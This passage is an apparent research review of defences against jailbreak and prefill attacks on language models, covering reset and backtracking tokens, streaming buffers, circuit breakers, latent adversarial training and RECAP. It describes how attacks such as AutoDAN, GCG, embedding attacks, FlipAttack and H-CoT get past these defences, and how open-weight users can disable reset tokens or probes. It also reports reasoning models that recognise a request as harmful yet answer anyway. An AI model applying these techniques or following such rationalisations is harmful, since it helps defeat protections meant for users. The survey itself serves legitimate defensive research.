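The prefill was only a short promise to help, so this was a mild test. Supervised training alone lowered the attack success rate with the prefill on Llama from 85.6% to 25.2%, and the model reset in 66.7% of answers. So it had learned to reset after a prefill, although it rarely did so in answers it began itself.

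The adaptive attack optimizes for producing a harmful answer and preventing a reset at the same time, using about four times the usual computation for GCG. On Llama, it nearly halved the reset rate compared with plain GCG, but its attack success rate was only 4.5 percentage points higher. On Gemma, its attack success rate was slightly lower than plain GCG's.

AutoDAN did better than the adaptive attack on both models, even though it was not designed to defeat resets. It generates long prompts in natural language that resemble jailbreaks written by people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it works because these prompts differ so much from anything in the training data.

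The reset rates suggest another reason. Under AutoDAN, Llama reset 84.5% of its answers, but 37.0% of attacks still succeeded. At most 15.5% of answers had no reset, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reset and still gave a harmful answer. The attack prompt stays in the context after a reset and can influence the second attempt as it did the first. The researchers point out that a provider could return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. On these figures, that would cap AutoDAN's success on Llama at 15.5%. It would help Gemma much less, because Gemma reset only 23.5% of its answers under this attack.

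### Taking back a sentence instead of the whole answer

A full reset suits a request that the model should refuse, since nothing in the draft is worth keeping. But if several pages of working code contain one offensive comment, a full reset discards the good code too. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained models to go back to a chosen point in the answer.

A BSAFE model writes a backtrack token, repeats the passage it is removing, writes a replace token and then gives a safer version. One sample answer describes a good leader and includes the sentence "He is smart and confident." The correction changes "He is" to "They are" and leaves the rest of the answer alone. Each safety policy has its own versions of the tokens, so a provider can make corrections under one policy more or less likely, for example by relaxing a medical policy for a medical researcher.

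The researchers had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model generate 128,000 question-and-answer training pairs containing harmful passages and their corrections. On 100 test prefills that start helpfully and turn harmful partway through, the attack success rate for Gemma-2-9B was 52% after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% with a method they call resetting, and 9% with BSAFE. On 300 HEx-PHI requests with harmful prefills, BSAFE lowered the rate from 61.0% to 5.7%.

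These are large reductions, but the 100 examples closely resemble the training data. The comparison with resetting is also unclear because the description of the experiment attributes resetting to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples do not delete anything. The 45% may therefore not measure how well Zhang and colleagues' reset token would do.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to repeat the harmful passage. The model writes a category token naming the type of violation, then a step-back token giving the number of tokens to delete. To remove a 12-token insult, it would write the category for toxicity, a token meaning "step back 12", and then the rest of the answer. The deleted words remain in the model's context, but separate software removes them from the text the user sees.

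The researchers also changed the training data, after finding that a model trained on the original BSAFE data lost to an ordinary instruction-tuned model in 71.8% of quality comparisons. They started with a good, safe answer from the model they were going to train and inserted a harmful passage where it fitted the context. They then used the original answer to determine how many tokens to delete and what text to continue with. They call this supervised stage BSAFE+. Its printed formula leaves the harmful passage out of the model's context, presumably by mistake, because a model trained that way would learn to step back with nothing to delete.

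In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, and a second language model, the critic, looks for violations. The reward depends on what the model did about them:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gave a safe answer without stepping back | +1.0 |
| Removed a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1.0 |
| Removed a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Stepped back when there was no violation | −0.5 |
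| Left a violation in place | −1.0 |

Suppose the text so far contains a violation with probability p, and that a correction would succeed. The expected reward is p − 0.5(1 − p) for stepping back and −p + (1 − p) for carrying on safely, so stepping back is better once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Because this threshold is below 50%, the rewards favour making some needless corrections over missing violations.

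The table also gives the same reward to an answer that was safe from the start and one that the model had to correct, which does little to discourage the model from writing harmful text that it can later correct. Consistent with this, most of the safety gain in one experiment on harmful requests came from corrections rather than safer first drafts. The ASR was 24% for the instruction-tuned model and 1% for the fully trained model. The trained model's ASR rose to 18% when the researchers blocked its backtracking tokens, and to 7% when they blocked them only in the middle of answers.

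Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the researchers compared the two stages of training:

| Test | Instruction-tuned | BSAFE+ | BSAFE+ and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 24–28% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Attack placed in the middle of an answer | 68–81% | 3–6% | 3–7% |

Reinforcement learning made a large difference on plain harmful requests, where the model has to correct its own mistakes, but added almost nothing against attacks in the middle of an answer, which resemble the supervised examples. Even a critic with only 82% accuracy on a small validation set produced models with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% to 4% on plain harmful requests.

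Sel and colleagues also report that GCG succeeded 65.6% of the time on AdvBench without the new training and 4.7% with it. On HEx-PHI, the rates were 36.5% and 4.3%. An adaptive version of GCG did no better. But the two baseline rates, and two more for attacks that vary the sampling settings, are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024. Sel and colleagues' 2026 paper describes training only Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and it doesn't specify which model was used in this comparison. If the baseline rates come from the older work, the difference reflects a change of model as well as the new training.

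### When the user has already read the text

Zhang and colleagues' system deletes the draft only after the model has finished writing. Many applications stream an answer, displaying each part as the model writes it, so their users may have read or copied a harmful passage before it disappears.

The application can avoid this by holding back the latest tokens in a buffer. Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer for their step-back method, but the buffer has to be at least as long as the passage the model deletes. A full reset after 300 tokens would require holding back all 300, while a reset after one word, as in the manifesto example, needs hardly any delay.

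Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *CARE*, using an external safety classifier instead of a trained reset. Their system hides the latest tokens from the user while the classifier checks the text. If the classifier finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens, restores the model's earlier internal state and generates replacements.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 40-token buffer, regenerating the hidden tokens left 10.06% of answers harmful. Having the model first criticise its draft, and using the criticism to guide the new text, lowered the rate to 4.53%. Deleting the text is evidently not enough if the model tries again from the same position without new guidance.

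Longer buffers lowered the harmful rate to about 1%, at an average wait of around 120 tokens, while with extra attempts it levelled off at about 4.5%. Answer quality declined gradually as the system intervened more. One likely reason longer buffers worked better is that they make more of a harmful passage available to the classifier before the user sees its beginning. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a classifier checking a stream has no access to the tokens still to come. *SentGuard* (2026) also uses a waiting buffer but checks the text sentence by sentence.

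Some systems stop a streamed answer without retracting the text already sent. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can end an answer after the API has delivered part of it. The API then reports a refusal as the reason for stopping. An earlier version, *Streaming refusals*, says that the API adds no refusal message, so the developer must decide what to tell the user. The developer must also reset the conversation before continuing, for example by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the refusal.

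Another approach is to stop an unsafe answer before there is anything to delete. *SafeRI* (2026), which works on models that take images as well as text, cuts unsafe training answers just before the first clearly risky token, then adds a phrase such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The user can read the whole answer, including the change of direction. However, the system's risk score at each token can affect only later tokens, so a late warning cannot remove what the model has already written.

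### When the user controls the decoder

The decoder is the software that picks each token and assembles the answer. A company can run it on its own servers and prevent users from interfering with the reset token, which deletes what the model has written. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs the decoder themselves and can keep the deleted text or stop the model from writing the reset token.

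The effect of losing the reset token depends on how safe the model's drafts are. When Zhang and colleagues strongly lowered the token's probability, their Llama model's rate of unsafe responses about doubled, which puts it at roughly 3%, still below the 5.2% of the model trained without resets. For the step-back model, blocking backtracking removed most of the benefit. A model trained on recovery examples avoids this weakness because it refuses in ordinary words and doesn't need separate software to delete text.

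Further training can also weaken the reset. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports testing the reset method on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct after fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. The ASR was 13.7% for direct requests and between 42.9% and 63.5% for three other kinds of prompt. On the kind with the lowest of those three rates, a model with ordinary supervised safety training had an ASR of 41.4% in what appears to be the same setting, so the reset gave no extra protection there.

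## Can training redirect the internal states that produce harmful text?

Training can redirect these states in open-weight models of around 8 billion parameters, and in the first published tests this made most prefill attacks fail. Recovery examples and backtracking teach a model which tokens to write after a harmful beginning. Representation rerouting instead disrupts the computation that produces harmful tokens, so the model often writes nonsense rather than a refusal. Other methods also change internal states but aim to make the model refuse normally.

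### Why hidden states might help

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the token's hidden state. In a model of this size, the list has several thousand entries. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states of that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's state. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

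Researchers treat a hidden state as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts. They can find such a direction by averaging the states for many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for many harmless ones. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that one direction tracks whether a prompt is harmful and another tracks whether the model will refuse. Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

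Training on internal states could have two advantages over training on words. Harmful answers that say the same thing in different words should have similar states, so the training might carry over to wordings that were not in the data. The states also arise wherever the model writes harmful text, whether at the fifth token or the five-hundredth.

Chua and colleagues provide some evidence for the second point from successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The harm and refusal directions were both weak while the models read a CodeAttack prompt, which hides the request in a programming task. A persona attack weakened only the refusal direction, and PAIR weakened only the harm direction. Once the models were writing their answers, the harm direction became active again under all three attacks, though only moderately under CodeAttack. This agrees with the finding in *J-Anchor* that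 recognition of harm outlasts refusal.

However, the researchers found the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful answers will tend to align with it. The result shows that the model's internal states differ between harmful and harmless text, but it doesn't show that the model could easily act on that difference.

### How representation rerouting works

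Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced representation rerouting in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They say a model trained this way has "circuit breakers" because harmful text should interrupt its processing, much as a fault interrupts an electrical circuit.

The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The retain set contains text that the model being trained should process as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

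Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, so they changed its training data in two ways. They removed the user's request from some harmful examples, leaving only the answer, to produce the internal states that arise after an attack has got past the refusal. They also added ordinary refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse.

At each step, the original model and the model in training read the same text. Let h be a hidden state in the original model and h′ the corresponding state in the new one. The loss is

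L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h′‖ on retained text

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term therefore turns harmful states away from their original direction, and the second keeps the other states where they were.

In two dimensions, suppose the original state for a piece of harmful text is (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, the new state is also (3, 4), so the cosine is 1 and the first term is at its maximum. If training turns the state to (5, 0), the cosine falls to (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.6. At (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and the term disappears. Turning the state to (−3, −4) would give a cosine of −1, but the max function keeps the term at zero, so going past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. If the same turn from (3, 4) to (4,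 −3) happened on retained text, the second term would be the length of (1, −7), or about 7.1. Keeping the total loss low therefore requires a change that affects harmful text and little else.

Cosine doesn't depend on length, so (40, −30) satisfies the first term as well as (4, −3) does. Zou and colleagues found that states often became much longer after the circuit breakers triggered, although the loss doesn't reward length. The loss also doesn't determine the new direction, because a space with thousands of dimensions has infinitely many directions at right angles to the original, compared with only two in a two-dimensional space.

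The weights a and b change over the T training steps:

a = α(1 − t/2T), b = αt/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10, so a fell from 10 to 5 while b rose from 0 to 5. Training therefore starts by disrupting harmful states and gradually gives more weight to preserving other states. The researchers applied the rerouting term at layers 10 and 20, on both the user's text and the answer. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, in layers 0 to 20. Training ran for 150 steps with batches of 16 examples, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

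### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested each model without an attack and under nine kinds of attack, using requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful behaviours. They classified the answers with a classifier released with HarmBench and checked the results by hand.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
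| Prefill | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Input embedding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Added direction in hidden states | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

An input-embedding attack works like GCG, but instead of choosing real tokens, it directly adjusts the numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. This requires access to the weights. The last named attack changes the hidden states themselves. The training did not use any of these attacks, so the results support the view that disrupting harmful states works against many ways of reaching them. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG resisted it slightly better, giving harmful answers to 7.8% of GCG attacks, but it still gave harmful answers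 to 46.9% of the prefill attacks.

The prefill was a single sentence promising to help, adapted to each request, and contained none of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues say that a more specific prefill can be more effective. Such a prefill might also trigger the circuit breakers sooner, because they respond to harmful text, but the reported attack success rates do not show whether it does.

They also tested software agents, which carry out tasks by calling functions such as one that sends email. Some companies let developers force the model to begin with a particular function call, which has much the same effect as a prefill. With forced calls, Llama-3 complied with 82% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14% afterwards. A system prompt telling it to avoid harm lowered the rate only to 78%.

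Rerouting may not need an example of every attack, but its protection depends on how well the training data cover the harmful content it is meant to block. When the researchers trained separate models on six categories of harm, each resisted attacks best in its own category and in similar ones. A model trained on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalised better than one trained on cybercrime.

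### What the model writes instead

The rerouting loss does not train the model to refuse. Llama-3 can still refuse a direct harmful request because the retain set preserves refusals. If an attack gets past that refusal, the model typically starts to comply and then switches to what Zou and colleagues call "meaningless outputs".

The switch can happen before or after the model starts writing. When the prefill was the start of a recipe for an illegal drug, the hidden states changed sharply while the model was still reading it. When the drug's name was spelled with hyphens between the letters, Mistral's circuit breakers triggered only after the model had begun writing. A late interruption, like a late refusal, could therefore leave some harmful text in the response.

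When an innocent question triggers the circuit breakers by mistake, the user gets nonsense, which is less useful than a refusal. Nonsense is also harder to count than refusals, so the researchers' test for over-refusal looked for improbable text as well as refusal phrases. They suggest adding a detector that stops the answer and displays a message when the circuit breakers have triggered.

A detector can also replace rerouting. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of an otherwise unchanged model. If a probe flagged any token of the answer as harmful, the system stopped and refused. Averaged over five test settings on Llama-3, the attack success rate was 32.6% with no added defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where the rate was 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with rerouting. However, the attacks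 did not target the probes, and anyone running their own copy of the model could switch a probe off.

### Training refusals while disturbing the states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on hidden states but is meant to preserve refusals. During training, an automated attacker changes the model's hidden states to make it comply, and the model learns to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) points out that this can expose weaknesses without requiring a prompt that triggers them.

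Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. Each example contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find a change δ to the hidden states, no larger than a set limit, that makes P(h | x, δ) as high as possible.
2. With δ in place, update the model's weights to make r more likely and h less likely.

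The attacker changes states at four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt. These changes still affect later tokens because the model uses the prompt's states to compute theirs. The method aims to make the model refuse in ordinary words even when something has pushed its states towards compliance, whereas rerouting tries to make harmful states unusable.

The researchers compared this with refusal training without any attacker:

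| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before | Refusal training | Refusal training with attacks on embeddings and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Most of the improvement against prefills came from refusal training alone. Besides raising the probability of the refusal, its loss lowers that of the harmful answer, which may explain why refusal training helps beyond the opening. The training in the last column adds two kinds of attacker at once, so the further improvement is not due to LAT alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge labelled harmful were harmless, so the true rates may be lower. They found the method difficult to tune and tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

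### Giving harmful states a destination

Rerouting pushes harmful states away from their original direction without specifying where they should go, so two harmful texts can end up in unrelated states that produce different nonsense. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), or RepBend, changes the loss to bring harmful states closer together. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) instead finds safety features already present in a weakly aligned model and trains the model's states towards them.

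Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, provide a useful comparison because they tested several of these losses together. Their triplet loss on harmful text is

max(0, distance(h′, c) − distance(h′, h) + m)

Here h is the original harmful state, h′ is the new one, and c is the average of the new harmful states in the batch. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to c than to h by at least the margin m. This pulls harmful states together, which should encourage uniform replies such as refusals. A corresponding term keeps harmless states near their original positions and away from c. In one variant, an attack inside the model searches for harmful states that are hard to tell from harmless ones, much as in LAT.

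They tested the defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REINFORCE-GCG, a later version of GCG, and with embedding attacks. For the embedding attacks, they tried six settings per request and kept the most harmful answer:

| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.5% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
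| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with internal attacker | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

Embedding attacks succeed against circuit breakers far more often here than in the original evaluation, which reported a 9.6% success rate. Schwinn and Geisler had also reported this weakness in 2024. Part of the difference comes from keeping the best of six attempts. With one setting at a time, the average success rate was 38.7% under the HarmBench judge.

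The choice of judge matters even more. Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge tends to label an answer harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is incoherent. Rerouted models often produce such answers, so the judge probably overstates how much useful harmful information an attacker gets from them.

The triplet loss did better than circuit breakers under both judges, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 49% with RepBend. The triplet results come from small samples of 41 requests for the embedding attacks and 80 for the others. Simko and colleagues found Mistral-7B harder to protect than Llama-3. They did not report a plain prefill test.

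### Making refusal harder to switch off

The methods above mostly act on harmful states. Another approach is to make the refusal direction more reliable. HARC trains a model so that harmful text activates both the harm and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, its loss includes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where each p is the cosine between the hidden state and the direction in question. If m were 0.5 and the cosines were 0.7 and 0.2, the harm term would be zero and the refusal term 0.3, so training would strengthen only the refusal direction. A similar loss applies to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Training cut the average ASR by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues considered only attacks in the prompt, so these results do not show whether HARC helps against prefills.

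*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) removes refusal-related features from the model's hidden states during training and trains the model to refuse without them.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* repeats this kind of removal until refusal no longer depends on any single direction. The paper shows why that might be necessary. When the researchers removed one refusal direction from Llama-3-8B, its ASR on plain harmful requests rose from 2.5% to 92.0%. They call such a model fail-open, meaning that one failure is enough to disable its safety. Their method trains the model in ten rounds:

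1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from the states at every layer and token while the model processes harmful examples.
3. Train the model to refuse despite the removal, and to answer harmless requests as it did originally.

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Any refusal the model learns in the next round has to depend on what remains.

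After the ten rounds, the researchers removed all ten directions from Llama-3-8B at once, and the ASR rose only from 0% to 1%. A comparison model had been trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, so it could still use earlier ones. Removing all ten from that model raised the ASR to 97%. The last five directions from the full method were barely active on harmful prompts, so the model may have far fewer than ten working backup directions, or it may also refuse by means that no single direction captures.

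This is the most broadly tested of the later methods. Across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and six prompt-based attacks, its average ASR was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for LAT and 11.1% for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The difference from LAT could be due to chance. The average for recovery examples depends heavily on Gemma-2-9B, where the ASR was 39.6%, while the other four models averaged 4.0%.

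On that Gemma model, FlipAttack, which scrambles the request and has the model decode it, succeeded 82% of the time with or without the recovery training. The attack reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When the researchers restored that activity, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%. Training on late refusals evidently left this model dependent on a single refusal direction.

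However, backup directions did not reliably help against prefills. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B resisted them well, but the average attack success rate (ASR) after training was still 21.7%. Almost four fifths of that came from Llama-3-8B, whose ASR stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though it did best against the prompt-based attacks, with an average ASR of 0.5%. The prefills were also mild, since they came from the compliant openings that GCG uses as targets.

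A likely reason is that every refusal in the training data began at the first token. The model learned several ways to start a refusal but saw no examples of refusing after it had begun to comply. This fits the paper's conclusion that some models may need training aimed at prefills, but it does not explain why the Gemma and Qwen models did so well. DeepRefusal, an earlier method in the paper's comparison, combines such training with removing a refusal direction, but the prefill test did not include this method.

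## Do reasoning models recover when their thinking starts out wrong?

Small open-weight reasoning models often do not recover. They tend to continue flawed reasoning that someone else has inserted into their thinking, and they also reason their way into answering requests they have just described as harmful. Reinforcement learning that starts from flawed reasoning corrects much of this. The best-known method, RECAP, raised the share of safe answers after injected harmful reasoning to about 98% in its developers' tests. A rival group measured smaller benefits, and no benefit on one model.

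### Two places for a harmful beginning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. For a request x, a chain of thought z and an answer y,

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

An attacker can put harmful text at the start of the chain of thought z, the answer y, or both. The model can recover in the chain of thought by rejecting the harmful plan, or in the answer by refusing despite that plan. If the attacker writes the whole chain of thought, the model can recover only in the answer.

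Reasoning models rarely open with a refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that words like "Okay" and "Alright" come to dominate the predictions for the first token of the thinking, whether or not the final answer is harmful. When these models do refuse, they therefore normally do so later.

A model's thinking affects whether it refuses or complies. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models and found that this choice varied much less when the chain of thought was held constant. In distilled models, which learn from reasoning written by a larger model, small differences in the first sentence of the thinking could determine the choice. So a few early tokens can still decide the outcome, but they are now in the thinking rather than the response.

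### How far injected reasoning sways a model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested this by making models continue each other's reasoning. They first released the work in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Most of their models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model. The researchers took the first 200 words that the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the least safe, wrote about each of 313 harmful requests, and placed them at the start of the other models' thinking. They then did the same with the reasoning of the 32-billion version. The table gives the share of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe:

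| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

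The largest distilled model lost the most safety, so being larger did not protect it. Qwen3-4B became less safe even when given the opening from the 32B model, which is less safe than Qwen3-4B is on its own. The models seem to take on the quality of the reasoning they are given, good or bad.

Peng and colleagues report that the better opening increased safety by 91.7%. That figure is the average of each model's percentage change, and most of it comes from the smallest model, which started at 14%. Average safety across the four models that received another model's reasoning rose from about 44% to 64%.

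The same effect appeared in mathematics, but it was smaller. Starting from weak reasoning lowered the accuracy of four of the five distilled models by 1 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that the safety failures are one case of a general tendency to continue a line of thought.

### How RECAP trains a model to overrule bad reasoning

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful answer or from bad reasoning. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) lets the model practice recovering from bad reasoning by starting some training attempts with reasoning that leads toward the wrong response.

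For harmful requests, the prefill contains reasoning in favor of complying. The researchers sampled five chains of thought per request from the distilled 7B model, kept one that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, and cut it to 500 words. If the classifier flagged none, they used the one it rated least safe. For harmless requests, the prefill contains reasoning in favor of refusing. To get these prefills, they first trained the 7B model on safety data alone until it rejected nearly anything that sounded dangerous. In one example, the user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the prefill begins with the judgment that the question is unsafe.

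The model then continues the thinking and writes an answer. The reward depends only on the request and the final answer, so a model that follows the prefill gets a low reward in both cases. A model that always refuses also gets a low reward on the half of these requests that are harmless.

Training uses DAPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with 16 attempts per request. Each attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

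A = (R − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts recover from a harmful prefill and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. As with recovery examples, the update applies only to tokens after the prefill. If every attempt earns 0, DAPO discards the request, so under all-or-nothing rewards the model must sometimes recover by chance before it can learn to do so reliably. In the main experiments, the safety reward was a continuous classifier score, which can rank even failed attempts.

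The training set had 5,000 requests: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that are prone to over-refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the requests in the first two groups received prefills, and none of the mathematics problems did.

### What RECAP gained with and without prefills

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with plain DAPO on the same requests, which isolates the effect of the prefills. Higher scores are better in every row:

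| Test | Llama-8B, untrained | Llama-8B, plain RL | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, untrained | Qwen-14B, plain RL | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Same, harmful reasoning injected | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak prompts | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress prompts | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
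| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

Models trained with plain reinforcement learning already handled direct harmful requests safely, but they still failed about one time in five when their thinking had a bad start. RECAP prevented nearly all of these failures. The test prefills came from a different model than the training prefills, though both models belong to the same distilled family. In another experiment, a Qwen3-4B model trained on prefills from a small Llama model did just as well as one trained on prefills from the distilled Qwen model.

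The claim that recovery carries over to ordinary inputs, with no injected reasoning, rests on tests using WildJailbreak and Fortress, two sets of disguised harmful requests. RECAP scored 12 to 18 points higher than plain reinforcement learning on these tests. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for plain reinforcement learning. Three human annotators rated a sample of 250 answers and found 92.8% safe with RECAP and 82.0% without it.

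RECAP models usually first reconsider well after an injected passage ends, so they have not simply learned to object at that point. After a harmful prefill, 68.9% of first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own thinking, and 12.0% came in the last quarter. In one printed example, the request spells out a banned gun part in circled letters, and the model works out what the letters mean before it turns away from the request.

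Prefilling the model's reasoning for every harmful request during training made it less safe than doing so for half of them, apparently because it no longer learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. Safety improved as prefills grew from 100 to 500 words, but fell at 700. Using safe reasoning as the prefill for harmful requests was worse than using no prefill, because the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given.

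The researchers also wrote the entire chain of thought for the model, so that it could recover only in its answer. The RECAP models still gave safe answers to 98.1% and 96.5% of harmful requests, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after plain reinforcement learning. Practice at overruling bad thinking evidently also made their answers depend less on their thinking. Peng and colleagues retrained the reset-token method from *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* on the 8B model, and it scored only 67.5% after injected reasoning, below plain reinforcement learning. A single restart may work better for a short draft than for a long argument, although Peng and colleagues were testing their own version of a competing method.

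### Learning from the model's own mistakes

A model's own errors may differ from flawed reasoning written by another model, so *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collects flawed reasoning from the model being trained. A safety classifier checks the model's thinking token by token. When it flags two tokens in a row, the system saves the thinking up to the first unsafe token. In later attempts, the model starts from these saved passages and earns a reward if its answer is safe. The system stores a fixed number of passages and drops the oldest first, so the examples reflect the model's recent errors.

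The researchers also ran RECAP. On WildJailbreak, the share of safe answers was:

| Model | Plain RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

RECAP improved the distilled models by about 5 points but did not help Qwen3-8B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed prefills help less as models become better at reasoning. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B, where RECAP raised the WildJailbreak score from 80.7% to 90.7%. The two groups used different training requests and rewards, and each found its own method best, so the size of RECAP's advantage is uncertain.

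RECAP and Self-ReSET both did poorly against H-CoT, an attack that builds a harmful aim gradually into reasonable-looking steps. The 7B model gave safe answers 2.0% of the time with RECAP and 23.5% with Self-ReSET. For the 8B model, the rates were 10.5% and 37.0%. A model can turn back only if it detects a problem in its reasoning, and H-CoT is designed to avoid detection.

### Identifying harm and answering anyway

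When a reasoning model gives an unsafe answer, however, it has often already written that the request is harmful. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts through several reasoning models and used a second language model to check whether the thinking had identified a risk. It had in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They call it self-jailbreak when a model identifies a risk but gives an unsafe answer anyway. In more than 55% of these cases, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless.

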